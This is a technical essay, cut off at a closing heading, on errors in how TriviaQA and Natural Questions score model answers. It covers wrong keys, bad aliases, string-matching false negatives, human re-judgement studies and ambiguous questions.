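The key was at fault in six of 100 errors, but that share depends on how weak the system was. BiDAF got about 60% of the development questions wrong, so three wrong keys per 100 errors corresponds to about 1.8% of all questions. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the wrong keys remain, so they account for a larger share of its misses. GPT-5.2 missed 9.2% of TriviaQA questions in Ma and Hewitt's test. If 1.8% of those questions also had a wrong key, that would account for about a fifth of its misses. Three cases are far too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could easily be half or twice as large. Either way, a model scoring in the nineties is close to the point where the key's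 mistakes affect its score as much as its own do.

### Faulty aliases

An alias can be wrong even when the quiz writer's answer is right. *What's in a Name?* checked 50 examples that aliases had added to TriviaQA's training data and found a wrong alias in 3 of them. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be from about 1% to 17%.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) give examples of the bad lists in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. They were studying ways to predict when a language model is likely to be wrong, and graded responses with several LLM judges that used different models and instructions. They read the 15 TriviaQA questions on which the judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. Because they chose the questions with the most disagreement, this sample can't show how common such problems are.

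One TriviaQA question asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*. The quiz site's answer was "Sutherland", meaning Donald Sutherland. The alias list is for Sutherland in the Scottish Highlands, so it includes "Sutherlandshire", "County of Sutherland" and the Gaelic name "Cataibh", but not "Donald Sutherland".

Another question is what the kodkod, margay, oncilla and caracal are all types of, and its gold answer is "(Wild) at". Ielanskyi and colleagues suspect that the site had "(Wild) Cat" and that a letter went missing when the team extracted the answer. "Cats", "wild cats" and "felines" all score 0 under exact match. A third question is just "A Tale of Two Cities?", and its answer is Charles Dickens. The team removed only questions with fewer than four tokens, so this one stayed in.

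The Sutherland error seems to come from matching the answer to a Wikipedia title without using the question. The first Hugging Face copy has many more errors like it.

| Question asks for | Gold answer | Some of the accepted aliases |
|---|---|---|
| The cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* | Vienna | Capital of Austria; Vienna Porcelain |
| The musical with the song "Aquarius" | Hair | Curly hair; Hairbands |
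| The Queen's horse that won the 2013 Ascot Gold Cup | Estimate | Calculated guess; Overestimate |
| The group behind Huey Lewis | The News | Current events; Odd news |

Capital letters may cause some of these errors. The site's answer for the county that contains Lydd Airport was "KENT", and its aliases in the second Hugging Face copy are "KAZZ (AM)" and "K249DR", which look like the call signs of American radio stations. The software seems to have linked "KENT" to a station of that name, so the list has no alternative names for the county, such as "Kent, England".

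#### From a bad alias to a false positive

Matching an answer to the wrong thing replaces its list of accepted answers with the list for that thing. This causes more false negatives than false positives. False positives are rare under exact match because the model would have to give a wrong answer that is on the list, and no sensible model will name the cat "Capital of Austria". The cat's name, Vienna, is still accepted because it is also the city's name. But "Donald Sutherland" can be marked wrong, because people usually give his full name and the list doesn't include it.

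Containment match makes false positives much more likely, because the alias only has to appear somewhere in the response. The two rules give the following results for the Sutherland question.

| Response | Exact match | Containment match |
|---|---|---|
| Sutherland | 1 | 1 |
| Donald Sutherland | 0 | 1 |
| Kiefer Sutherland | 0 | 1 |

Exact match rejects the correct answer, "Donald Sutherland", and containment match accepts "Kiefer Sutherland", his son's name. With the proper aliases, including "Donald Sutherland", exact match would score all three answers correctly. Containment match would still accept "Kiefer Sutherland", because the quiz site gave only the surname as its answer.

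Each additional alias is another string that containment match can find in a wrong response, and short aliases are the most likely to match by accident. One question asks which letter the arrow in the Amazon logo points to from the first "a", and the answer is Z. The loose rule that finds "Iran" in "Tirana" also marks the response "the letter n in Amazon" correct, because "Amazon" contains a z.

LLM judges don't avoid the problem entirely, because they usually see the gold answers too. A judge given a list of Scottish place names can grade by the list or by what it learned about the film in training, which is probably why Ielanskyi and colleagues' judges disagreed. Researchers still rely on reference answers of this kind. For example, *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains systems to detect false statements by language models, and labels a response as truthful if it agrees in meaning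 with the reference answer. TriviaQA is one of its seven benchmarks.

### A quiz writer's answer or a highlighted phrase

Both benchmarks accept several strings for many questions. In Natural Questions, a person highlighted each string after reading the question, so it is nearly always relevant, though it may be a poor answer. TriviaQA's aliases come from a list compiled without the question in mind. They include spellings and foreign names that no annotator would have highlighted, and sometimes related topics, such as the geography of the Scottish Highlands.

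Each TriviaQA question has one answer from one quiz writer, so nothing in the data distinguishes a wrong answer from a right one. In Natural Questions, five people annotated each development question, so a researcher can see when they disagreed. But the quiz writer knew what the question meant and usually added enough clues to rule out other readings, while the Natural Questions annotators had to guess what the Google user wanted.

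## How often is a correct answer marked wrong because it is worded differently?

In 2023, two teams read responses that the scorer had rejected to find out how many were correct. Their results suggest that string matching (exact match or containment match) marks about one in five correct answers wrong on Natural Questions and about one in ten on TriviaQA. The share is much larger when a model replies in full sentences and the scorer uses exact match.

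Different wording explains only about half of the rejected answers on Natural Questions. Most of the others were different answers that were also correct, or answers that were more or less specific than the gold answer. A longer list of synonyms would not have matched them.

### Twelve systems on 301 questions

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, drew 301 questions at random from NQ-open and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten search Wikipedia and take or compose an answer from the passages they find. The other two were the same closed-book model, OpenAI's InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), run once with no examples (zero-shot) and once with 64 questions and answers from the training set in the prompt (few-shot). The systems gave 3,612 responses, but many were the same, which left 1,490 distinct answers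 to judge.

Two of the paper's authors judged every answer without knowing which system had given it or whether it was a gold answer. They could use a search engine. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), mostly for questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date. A third person judged those, and the majority decided. The team then added every accepted answer to the key and scored the systems again. This can't lower a score, because the original gold answers stay in the key.

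The table shows six of the 12 systems. The last column is the difference between the two scores as a share of the human score.

| System | Exact match | Human judgement | Share of correct answers that exact match rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 71.4% | 82% |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 75.8% | 55% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 22% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 73.1% | 31% |
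| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% | 26% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 27% |

The four systems at the bottom of the table search Wikipedia. EMDR² had the highest exact-match score of the four, about half, but it answered nearly three quarters of the questions correctly. Zero-shot InstructGPT scored very low on exact match but was about as good as the specialised systems. It tends to write long statements with supplementary information, which almost never match a gold answer exactly.

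The two InstructGPT rows also show how much an exact-match score depends on the format of the answers. Adding 64 examples to the prompt raised the model's exact-match score from 12.6% to 33.9% but its accuracy by human judgement only from 71.4% to 75.8%, so the examples mostly taught the model to write its answers in the format of the answer key.

#### What happened to the ranking

Kamalloo and colleagues measured the change in ranking with Kendall's tau, a number that compares two orderings of the same items. One takes every pair of systems and checks whether both measures put the same system ahead. If $C$ is the number of pairs on which they agree, $D$ the number on which they disagree and $n$ the number of systems, then

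$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

$\tau$ is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for opposite orderings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Twelve systems make 66 pairs. In the paper's results, exact match and human judgement agree on the order of 39 pairs and disagree on 24, and the other three are ties. So $\tau = (39 - 24)/66 \approx 0.23$, a weak relationship. For token F1, $\tau$ is 0.37.

InstructGPT is involved in 17 of the 24 disagreements, because exact match ranks both of its versions below all ten specialised systems, while people rank both near the top. Without InstructGPT, 45 pairs remain and tau rises to 0.64. Exact match is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to the order of systems that all answer in short phrases, and it fails when one system answers in phrases and another in sentences.

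The sample is also small, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Few-shot InstructGPT's lead of 2.7 points over EMDR² is eight questions out of 301. The results rule out the 19-point deficit that exact match showed, but they don't establish that InstructGPT was better.

### Which correct answers exact match rejected

Of the 1,490 distinct answers, human judges marked 493 correct although they matched no gold answer. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted these 493 by the reason for the mismatch.

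| Reason for the mismatch | Share of the 493 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| The question has a list of correct answers, and the key is incomplete | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as an example of a government monopoly |
| A different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for when the 50th star joined the US flag |
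| The question is ambiguous or the key is wrong | 14% | "Mestizos" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where the key has "K'iche" |

The paper also describes mismatches between numbers, such as "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees". The four shares above already add up to 100%, so these presumably fall within one of them.

These are shares of distinct answers, not of each system's mistakes. A rejected answer counts once even if ten systems give it, but ten different phrasings of it count ten times. A model that writes a new sentence for every question therefore influences the breakdown more than one that gives common short answers.

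The largest group in the first row (11.4% of the 493) is answers that add or omit an inessential word, such as "citizens" and "ordinary citizens". Another 10.1% are sentences that contain the gold answer, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". Different forms of a name make up 9.3%. The rest of the row includes synonyms ("a virtual reality simulator" and "a virtual reality world"), more hedged answers ("Typically, no" and "not required in all jurisdictions") and differences in punctuation ("s-block" and "s block").

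Containment match would fix some of these errors. It accepts the sentence about Michael Jordan and accepts "ordinary citizens" when the gold answer is "citizens", but not "citizens" when the gold answer is "ordinary citizens". It still marks the answers involving Ambedkar's name and the virtual reality simulator wrong.

The other half of the table shows a different problem, in which a correct answer is not a rewording of the gold answer. Kamalloo and colleagues' main example is the question "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?", for which the gold answer is "Peking". One system answered "Jicheng", the name of an ancient city on the same site. Connecting the two names requires some knowledge of Chinese history. "Jicheng" is arguably the better answer, because "Peking" is only an older Western spelling of "Beijing".

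List questions have the same problem. One question asks for a list of strict nature reserves in the Philippines. The key has only six of the many reserves, so a model that names a correct one outside those six gets no credit. For "when was the canadian pacific railway started and finished?", the key has "between 1881 and 1885" and a system answered "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885". Kamalloo and colleagues grouped this mismatch with the list questions because the question asks for two things, but the answers differ only in wording.

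The boundaries between these groups are therefore somewhat arbitrary, and "half" is a rough figure. If EMDR²'s rejected answers followed the same pattern as the whole set, different wording would account for about 10 of the 20 points it gained from human judgement.

### Five systems on both benchmarks

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is a larger study that includes TriviaQA. Its dataset, EVOUNA, contains answers collected from five systems in April 2023, along with human verdicts on them. Four of the systems were GPT-3.5 (again text-davinci-003), ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot that searches the web. The fifth, DPR + FiD, was an older kind of system that searches Wikipedia and reads 100 passages. The team dropped questions with changing answers or unusable answer keys, which left 3,020 questions from NQ-open and 1,938 from TriviaQA.

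The human verdicts in EVOUNA follow a stricter standard than Kamalloo and colleagues'. The annotators judged whether a response was correct "according to the question and golden answers", and they kept factually wrong gold answers that had the right form. For example, the gold answer to whether *Star Wars* was a book or a film first is "film", though the novel came out before the film, so a model that says "book" is marked wrong. For "where do the greasers live in the outsiders?", the gold answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-3.5 said that the greasers live on the East Side of town, which is true in the novel, and the annotators marked both wrong. Misspelled answers also count as wrong.

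The human scores in EVOUNA therefore measure whether an answer means the same thing as the key. They mostly don't credit correct answers that differ in meaning from the key, such as "Jicheng", so the gap between them and string-matching scores is closer to the effect of wording alone.

In the table, "missed" is the share of the answers judged correct by people that string matching rejected.

| System | NQ-open: string match | NQ-open: human | NQ-open: missed | TriviaQA: string match | TriviaQA: human | TriviaQA: missed |
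|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 59.2% | 68.9% | 15% | 73.5% | 81.5% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7% | 65.5% | 23% | 71.0% | 78.4% | 10% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9% | 73.0% | 24% | 76.7% | 84.5% | 9% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8% | 78.8% | 22% | 82.1% | 90.2% | 9% |
| Bing Chat | 65.4% | 79.9% | 20% | 81.6% | 89.6% | 10% |

Another table in the paper gives different human scores, such as 70.3% for GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, but the paper's precision and recall figures for string matching are consistent only with the scores above.

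Across the five systems' answers to Natural Questions, string matching rejected a correct answer in 14.7% of cases and accepted a wrong one in 1.1%.

On Natural Questions, string matching scored the systems 10 to 17 points lower than human judgement did. It also changed their order, though less than the paper's description suggests. Only one pair swapped places, with DPR + FiD ahead of ChatGPT-3.5 by string matching and behind it by human judgement. String matching also badly distorted the size of the differences. ChatGPT-4 was 9.9 points better than DPR + FiD by human judgement but only 2.6 points better by string matching.

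On TriviaQA, every system scored 7 to 8 points lower by string matching than by human judgement, and the ranking was the same. ChatGPT-4's lead over DPR + FiD was 8.7 points by human judgement and 8.6 by string matching. Because the loss was nearly equal across systems, string matching makes their scores too low but hardly affects comparisons between them.

Different people judged different systems, which is a weakness of the study. One annotator judged DPR + FiD, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-3.5, a second judged ChatGPT-4 and a third judged Bing Chat. Another annotator checked 500 answers from each system and agreement was high, but a gap as small as the 1.1 points between Bing Chat and ChatGPT-4 on Natural Questions could come from differences between the judges.

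#### Why the older system lost less

Wang and colleagues used exact match to score DPR + FiD, which gives short answers, and containment match for the other four systems, which give long ones. Exact match is stricter, so it should have marked more of DPR + FiD's correct answers wrong, but on Natural Questions DPR + FiD had the smallest gap of the five. This is probably because systems of this kind train on the benchmark's own training questions. They learn the annotators' habits, such as how much of a phrase to include, which the chat models weren't trained to match.

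DPR + FiD and ChatGPT-3.5 were scored by different rules, but that doesn't explain why they swapped places. Every answer that passes exact match also passes containment match, so scoring DPR + FiD by containment could only have kept or widened its lead of 59.2% to 57.9%.

#### Why TriviaQA loses less than Natural Questions

TriviaQA's long alias lists are the obvious reason, since they usually include the form that a model chooses.

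The questions themselves probably matter as much. A quiz question contains so many clues that it rarely has a second correct answer or several acceptable levels of detail. Those problems caused about half of the rejections in Kamalloo and colleagues' sample of Natural Questions. EVOUNA's annotators also found TriviaQA easier to judge. Their Cohen's kappa was 97 to 100 on TriviaQA and 86 to 92 on Natural Questions, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

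The loss on TriviaQA is also similar across five quite different systems, at 9% to 10%. That would make sense if it came mostly from a fixed set of questions with poor answer keys, such as those that accept "CANADA (1988)" but not "Canada". Every system that knows the answer would be marked wrong on those questions, however it phrases its response. Nobody seems to have checked this directly.

### One model scored four ways

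Both teams tested text-davinci-003 without giving it examples, so their results show roughly how much of its lost score came from the scoring rule and how much from the answer key.

| Scoring | Score on NQ-open | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 14.6% | all 3,610 |
| Containment match | 50.7% | 3,020, after removals |
| Human judgement of agreement with the key | 65.5% | the same 3,020 |
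| Human judgement with a search engine | 71.4% | random sample of 301 |

Going from exact match to containment match recovers about 36 points. This part of the loss comes from comparing whole sentences with short phrases and has little to do with the answer key. People who judge by the key give scores another 15 points higher, because they accept differences of wording that containment match misses, such as "September 8, 2010" for "8 September 2010". The last step, of about 6 points, would be credit for correct answers that the key lacks altogether, although with 301 questions the sampling error is about 5 points either way.

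The comparison is loose, because the prompts may have differed and the 3,020 questions are the cleaner ones. Even so, most of the rise from 12.6% to 71.4% in Kamalloo and colleagues' study came from using exact match on a model that it doesn't suit.

### Models that follow instructions about format

The systems in both studies are old, and a current model will usually give a short answer if the prompt asks for one. This should prevent most of the scoring errors caused by full-sentence answers, but not those caused by the answer key.

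This only helps if the prompt asks for a short answer and the model gives one. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, lost about 24 points under exact match in Ma and Hewitt's tests. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) told six open models to answer TriviaQA questions "with a single word or phrase". They still had GPT-4o recheck every response that failed exact match, because they expected many false negatives and because models with little post-training don't always follow a requested format.

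The best recent evidence comes from *ECUAS$_n$* (2026), a paper on measuring how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. After removing questions with ambiguous wording, changing answers or nonsensical keys, the team asked seven models for their best guess to 455 TriviaQA questions and told them to give "ONLY the guess, no other words or explanation". They scored the responses twice. The automatic method accepted any response that contained a gold answer and passed the rest to an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For the human method, the team read the responses to the 199 questions on which at least one model had failed to match the key.

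| Model | Correct by automatic scoring | Correct by human judgement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 66.4% | 69.7% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.3% | 74.9% | 2.6 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 75.4% | 79.1% | 3.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 63.1% | 76.3% | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 86.2% | 88.1% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 93.6% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 95.6% | 3.1 |

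These models are weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, but two or three years newer than those in the 2023 studies. Six of the seven still have a gap of 2 to 4 points, even though the questions were clean, the answers were short and a judge rechecked rejected responses. Containment match alone would have left a gap at least as large, because the automatic method accepted everything that containment accepts and more. EVOUNA's gap of 7 to 8 points comes from string matching without a judge, so we can't tell from these figures whether the gap has shrunk.

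Like TriviaQA's wrong keys, this gap accounts for a larger share of the apparent errors of strong models. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 34 of the 455 questions wrong by automatic scoring but 20 by human judgement, so about two fifths of its apparent errors were correct answers. For the smallest Qwen model, the share was about a tenth.

Ministral 3 8B is the exception, with a 13-point gap that moved it from last place to fifth. The gap fell to 8 points with a different prompt that asked for a probability along with the guess. So some of the model's loss probably came from how it formatted its answers, despite the instruction to give only the guess.

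#### Answers that are too short

Asking for brief answers can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Liu and colleagues print a TriviaQA question that asks which island in Kent is the second largest of England's isles. Its gold answers are "Isle of Sheppey", "Isle of Sheppy", "Shurland Hall" and "Shurland House". A model that follows the instruction to use a single word and replies "Sheppey" would score 0 under both exact match and containment match, while "Shurland Hall", the name of a house on the island, would be marked correct.

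*Beyond Math and Code* (2026) measured the effect of accepting shortened answers. The paper compares ways of training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on 35,821 questions from TriviaQA, NQ-open and PopQA, another set of factual questions. Its scorer accepted a response that contained a gold answer, and also one that was contained in a gold answer, as "Sheppey" would be. Without the second rule, the original model's average score fell by 1.48 points. Some of the answers it lost may have been wrong ones that happened to match, so this model lost at most 1.48 points for correct answers in a shorter form.

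Sok and colleagues also told their models to give only the exact answer. They hand-checked 200 responses by Llama-3.1 8B to questions from MKQA, a set of Natural Questions queries translated into other languages. Their LLM judge had rejected 13 correct answers. Five gave just the year where the gold answer was a full date, such as "1776" for 4 July 1776. Others included "Fraternals" for fraternal twins and "114,000" for 114,194. Exact match would also have rejected these.

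#### Incomplete keys

Gaps in the answer key matter even more in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), which tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 TriviaQA questions and 3,000 from NQ-open. The scorer was more lenient than exact match because it removed introductory phrases from responses and accepted any string at least 85% similar to a gold answer. Cacioli checked 1,200 of its verdicts by hand and found a missed-match rate of 30.1% and a false-match rate of 1.3%. Missing aliases caused 57% of the missed matches, wordy responses caused 32%, and answers that fell just short of the similarity threshold caused the rest. The check doesn't separate the two benchmarks, and the models are small and dated, but the result fits the other evidence that cleaning up the format of responses leaves most of the problem unsolved.

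Cacioli argues that the missed matches don't affect the study's comparisons, because they lower every condition's score about equally. That is reasonable for this study, since most of its comparisons are between the same model at different temperatures (a setting for how random its word choices are). *A$^2$Search* (2025), which trains models to search for several answers to ambiguous questions, also supports the assumption. The team scored its systems by exact match and again with an LLM judge, and reached nearly the same conclusions about which were better.

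The assumption is less safe for models from different developers, or for the same model before and after training. In EVOUNA, string matching missed 15% of one system's correct answers to Natural Questions and 24% of another's, enough to reverse their order. In *Beyond Math and Code*, dropping the two-way rule, so that shortened answers no longer counted, lowered the original model's score by 1.48 points but lowered the score of the model trained with the paper's own method by only 0.31. That method's lead over a rival training method grew from 5.38 to 6.31 points.

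## How are ambiguous questions and answers at a different level of detail scored?

String matching treats every question as having one correct answer that people might word differently. But many questions in Natural Questions have several correct answers with different meanings, because the question is ambiguous or doesn't say how precise the answer should be. A model gets credit for one of these answers only if an annotator happened to choose the same reading and level of detail.

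### How a question comes to have several answers

Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) re-annotated 14,042 NQ-open questions in *AmbigQA* to find out how common ambiguous questions are. Annotators searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. If they found more than one, they rewrote the question for each answer, changing as little as possible, so that only that answer fitted. For the development and test questions, two people did this separately and a third checked and combined their work.

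The annotators found more than one answer for 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. The team sorted 100 of the development questions by the source of their ambiguity, and some had more than one source.

| What is unclear | Share | Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | In what season do Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy*? | 5 (informally), 7 (legally) |
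| Which properties count | 27% | How many episodes are in season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins*? | 25, or 26 with the bonus episode |
| Which person or thing | 23% | How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career? | 69.5 (Clay Matthews Jr.), 91.5 (Clay Matthews III) |
| What type of answer | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name"? | Hillsong Live (the group), Brooke Ligertwood (its lead singer) |
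| The date of asking | 13% | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | a different date for each season |
| Two questions in one | 3% | Who was British PM and viceroy during the Quit India movement? | Winston Churchill, Victor Hope |

A question can also leave the place unclear. One query asks who appointed the chief justice of the high court, and "the president of India" is right only if the query is about India.

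People often can't see the ambiguity until they look up the answer. For example, "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" has two possible answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. A classifier that saw only the question correctly judged whether it was ambiguous 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common label.

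The "about half" figure depends on how hard the annotators looked. The team told them to find every plausible answer, so the figure includes readings that few people would have in mind, such as the London premiere. Two annotators working separately often found different answers, and their lists had an F1 of 60.8 when scored against each other. After the third person's check, the F1 against the team's own answers on 50 questions was 89.0.

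### Why removing the page made it worse

In the original Natural Questions task, the Wikipedia page resolves most of these ambiguities. Without the page, the women's wins in 1998 and 2018 are as good an answer to the question about US Olympic hockey wins as the men's wins in the gold answer, but they score 0. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger argue that such a gold answer rewards systems that happen to make the same unstated assumptions. Those assumptions came from the page Google ranked highest, and the person who typed the query may have meant something else.

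AmbigQA's annotators chose their own pages, and for 29.4% of the development questions their answers didn't include the NQ-open answer. The team examined 50 of these cases. In 44%, the two sets of answers differed only in which stretch of text was marked. In 14%, the answer depended on the date, and in 10%, the NQ-open answer was less specific ("1979" instead of "June 1979" for the NBA's three-point line). In the other 26% that the team reported, the NQ-open answer was wrong. For example, NQ-open gives John Fitch as the first person inducted into the US National Inventors Hall of Fame, but he was the earliest-born inductee, and Thomas Edison was inducted first. These figures suggest that about 8% of the development questions have a wrong gold answer, though the estimate is rough and leaves out errors that both sets share.

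The NQ-open test set has disproportionately many vague questions because Lee and colleagues included any question for which at least one annotator had marked a short answer, as Min, Michael and colleagues confirm. A question that half of all annotators would answer has a 50% chance of entering the training data, where one person annotated each question, but a 97% chance of entering the test set, where five people did. For a third of the test questions, most of the five annotators found no short answer.

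This difficulty is harder to see in test scores because test questions have more gold answers, with 1.8 distinct ones on average against 1.2 for development questions. The team's system scored 42.2% on the test set when any gold answer counted and 31.1% when only the first one did. On the development set, the same change lowered its score only from 42.0% to 38.8%. So about a quarter of its test score came from additional gold answers, some of which are different wordings of the same answer and some of which answer a different reading of the question.

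### The EfficientQA competition

The largest test of how ambiguity affects scores came from a 2020 contest at the NeurIPS conference, described in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021). Entrants built question-answering systems that had to include all the knowledge they used, and three of the four tracks rewarded small systems. Google made new development and test sets in the same way as Natural Questions, using annotations from early 2019, and kept the test questions hidden. Each question had up to five reference answers. Eighteen teams made 39 submissions.

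The organisers scored the systems by exact match, then had three people separately rate each answer from the leading systems. Each rater worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, and decided whether it was ambiguous. The rater then marked the answer "definitely correct" if it was right under the usual reading, "possibly correct" if it was right under some reading or had been right at some time since the web began, and "definitely incorrect" otherwise. Two of the three raters had to support the final label, and a "definitely correct" vote also counted towards "possibly correct".

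In the table, the "possibly correct" column includes the definitely correct answers. The last column covers only questions that the organisers classed as unambiguous.

| System | Exact match | Definitely correct | Possibly correct | Definitely correct, unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB Hybrid | 53.89% | 67.38% | 79.88% | 82.65% |
| MS UnitedQA | 54.00% | 65.80% | 78.12% | 78.24% |
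| FB system | 53.33% | 65.18% | 76.09% | 79.12% |
| Soseki | 50.17% | 62.01% | 73.83% | 72.94% |
| R2-D2 | 47.28% | 58.96% | 70.33% | 69.71% |
| NAVER RDR | 32.06% | 42.23% | 54.95% | 49.71% |
| UCLNLP-FB | 33.44% | 39.40% | 47.37% | 42.06% |
| UCLNLP-FB (smaller) | 26.78% | 32.45% | 41.21% | 28.53% |

FB Hybrid, the best system by human rating, had an accuracy of 54% under exact match. Its accuracy rose 13.5 points to 67% when raters accepted definitely correct answers that exact match had rejected, and another 12.5 points to 80% when they also accepted answers that were correct under some interpretation of the question.

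#### What the raters accepted

The organisers took 50 questions where exact match had rejected a definitely correct answer and 50 where it had rejected a possibly correct one, and sorted them by the kind of mismatch.

| Kind of mismatch | Definitely correct | Possibly correct | Gold answer and system's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 60% | 22% | "about 930 BCE" / "around 930 BCE" |
| Unclear person, thing or event | 20% | 20% | "Ayesha" (the character) / "Elizabeth Debicki" (the actress) |
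| Different level of detail | 14% | 6% | "in Pawtucket" / "rhode island" |
| Unclear type of answer | 0% | 20% | "Somber News" (the episode) / "february 23 2013" (its air date) |
| Depends on the date | 0% | 18% | "Oklahoma Sooners" / "tcu horned frogs" |
| Not what the asker meant | 0% | 8% | "Racial tensions" / "economic downturns" |

Definitely correct answers were mostly rewordings, and possibly correct ones mostly came from a different reading of the question or a different date. The 14% for level of detail is close to the 15% that Kamalloo and colleagues found with different systems and judges.

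The raters often disagreed about how lenient to be. The question "who has the most superbowl rings" could be about anyone (including coaches), players only, or teams. All three raters called it ambiguous, but they gave three different verdicts on "Pittsburgh Steelers", the correct answer if the question means a team. For "Tom Brady", the correct answer if it means a player, two said "definitely correct" and none said "incorrect", although two coaches have more rings.

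#### Does ambiguity change the ranking?

Raters agreed on whether an answer was definitely correct 85.7% of the time, for a Cohen's kappa of 71.4. They agreed on whether a question was ambiguous 61.3% of the time, for a kappa of 22.6, which is only a little better than chance.

Because of this, the EfficientQA organisers counted a question as unambiguous only if none of the three raters had marked it ambiguous and at least three of the five original annotators had given a short answer. That left 51.5% of the questions. The organisers report that the overall ranking was the same on these questions, but in their figures MS UnitedQA and FB system swap second and third place. The percentages fit a subset of 340 questions, which would put the two systems three questions apart.

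Including ambiguous questions had little effect on how these eight systems ranked, but it narrowed the gaps between their scores. FB Hybrid led Soseki by 5.4 points on all questions and by 9.7 on the unambiguous ones.

Exact match ordered two of the 28 pairs of systems differently from the human ratings, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.86. One of those reversals changed the winner of the 500-megabyte category, which was UCLNLP-FB by exact match and NAVER RDR by human rating.

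This is reassuring only for systems of the same kind. All eight gave short answers drawn from Wikipedia and were trained largely on Natural Questions, so they probably learned to choose similar readings. A chat model may choose a different reading or none. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on questions with and without the detail that identifies what they are about. Removing that detail cut the share of correct answers from 59.9% to 31.8%, while the share of wrong answers stayed between 35% and 39%. The other responses to the vaguer questions, about a third, must have been requests for clarification or refusals. NQ-open gives such responses 0, so a model that asks what the user meant will score lower than an equally knowledgeable one that guesses.

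### Giving every answer, or asking back

AmbigQA handles ambiguous questions by asking systems to list all the answers. It scores the list with an F1 that counts whole answers instead of words.

The AmbigQA key for "Who played Kelly on *The Drew Carey Show*?" lists four actresses, each of whom played a different Kelly. One system answered only "Brett Butler", which gives it a precision of 1, a recall of 1/4 and an F1 of 0.4. NQ-open's key lists only Cynthia Watros, so the same answer scores 0 there, while "Cynthia Watros" alone would get full marks.

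A stricter version of the score also compares the system's rewritten questions with the annotators', to check whether it matched each answer to the right interpretation of the question. On development questions with several answers, the best system scored 31.7 for the answers alone and 8.0 when its edits to the question also counted. It usually gave too few answers.

Min, Michael and colleagues also looked at 20 questions for which their annotators had found only one answer. The system got 13 right (65%), compared with 42% by exact match on NQ-open. They took this as a sign that unmarked ambiguity makes systems look worse than they are. With 20 questions, the margin of error is about 20 points, and unambiguous questions may also be easier in other ways.

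A list of answers doesn't explain why there are several. Someone who asks who ruled France in 1830 probably doesn't know that a revolution that year replaced one ruler with another, so two bare names would puzzle them. Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022), in *ASQA*, therefore asked for one long answer that covers every reading and explains how the readings relate. They took the ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, dropped those with more than six readings or with doubtful readings, and had trained annotators write answers averaging 65 words for the remaining 6,316.

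ASQA's containment score is the share of a question's readings whose short answer appears in the long answer. Since a long answer could mention a name in the wrong connection, ASQA adds a second measure. A reading-comprehension model tries to answer each rewritten question using only the long answer, and token F1 compares its answers with the short gold answers. The overall score is the geometric mean of this second measure and ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the long answer's wording follows a human-written answer.

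| Who wrote the answer | Readings covered, by containment | Readings answered, by the reading model | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, from memory | 10.3 | 7.4 | 15.7 |
| T5, with five retrieved passages | 41.0 | 26.4 | 33.7 |
| People who had to find the readings themselves | 51.8 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| People given the readings and short answers | 98.4 | 77.4 | 61.8 |

The third row matters most to anyone who wants a complete answer key. People asked for a full answer covered only about half of the listed readings when they had to find them themselves. Some of the readings they missed are probably ones that few askers intend.

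A system can also ask the user to clarify. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides a clarifying question for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts a response as correct if it points out the ambiguity or answers each reading, and as a failure if it gives one answer without comment. NQ-open's exact match rewards giving one answer without comment. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) applies AmbigQA's approach to finance. It computes a reference answer for each reading of a vague question and checks which reading the system's answer states.

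### A year or a full date

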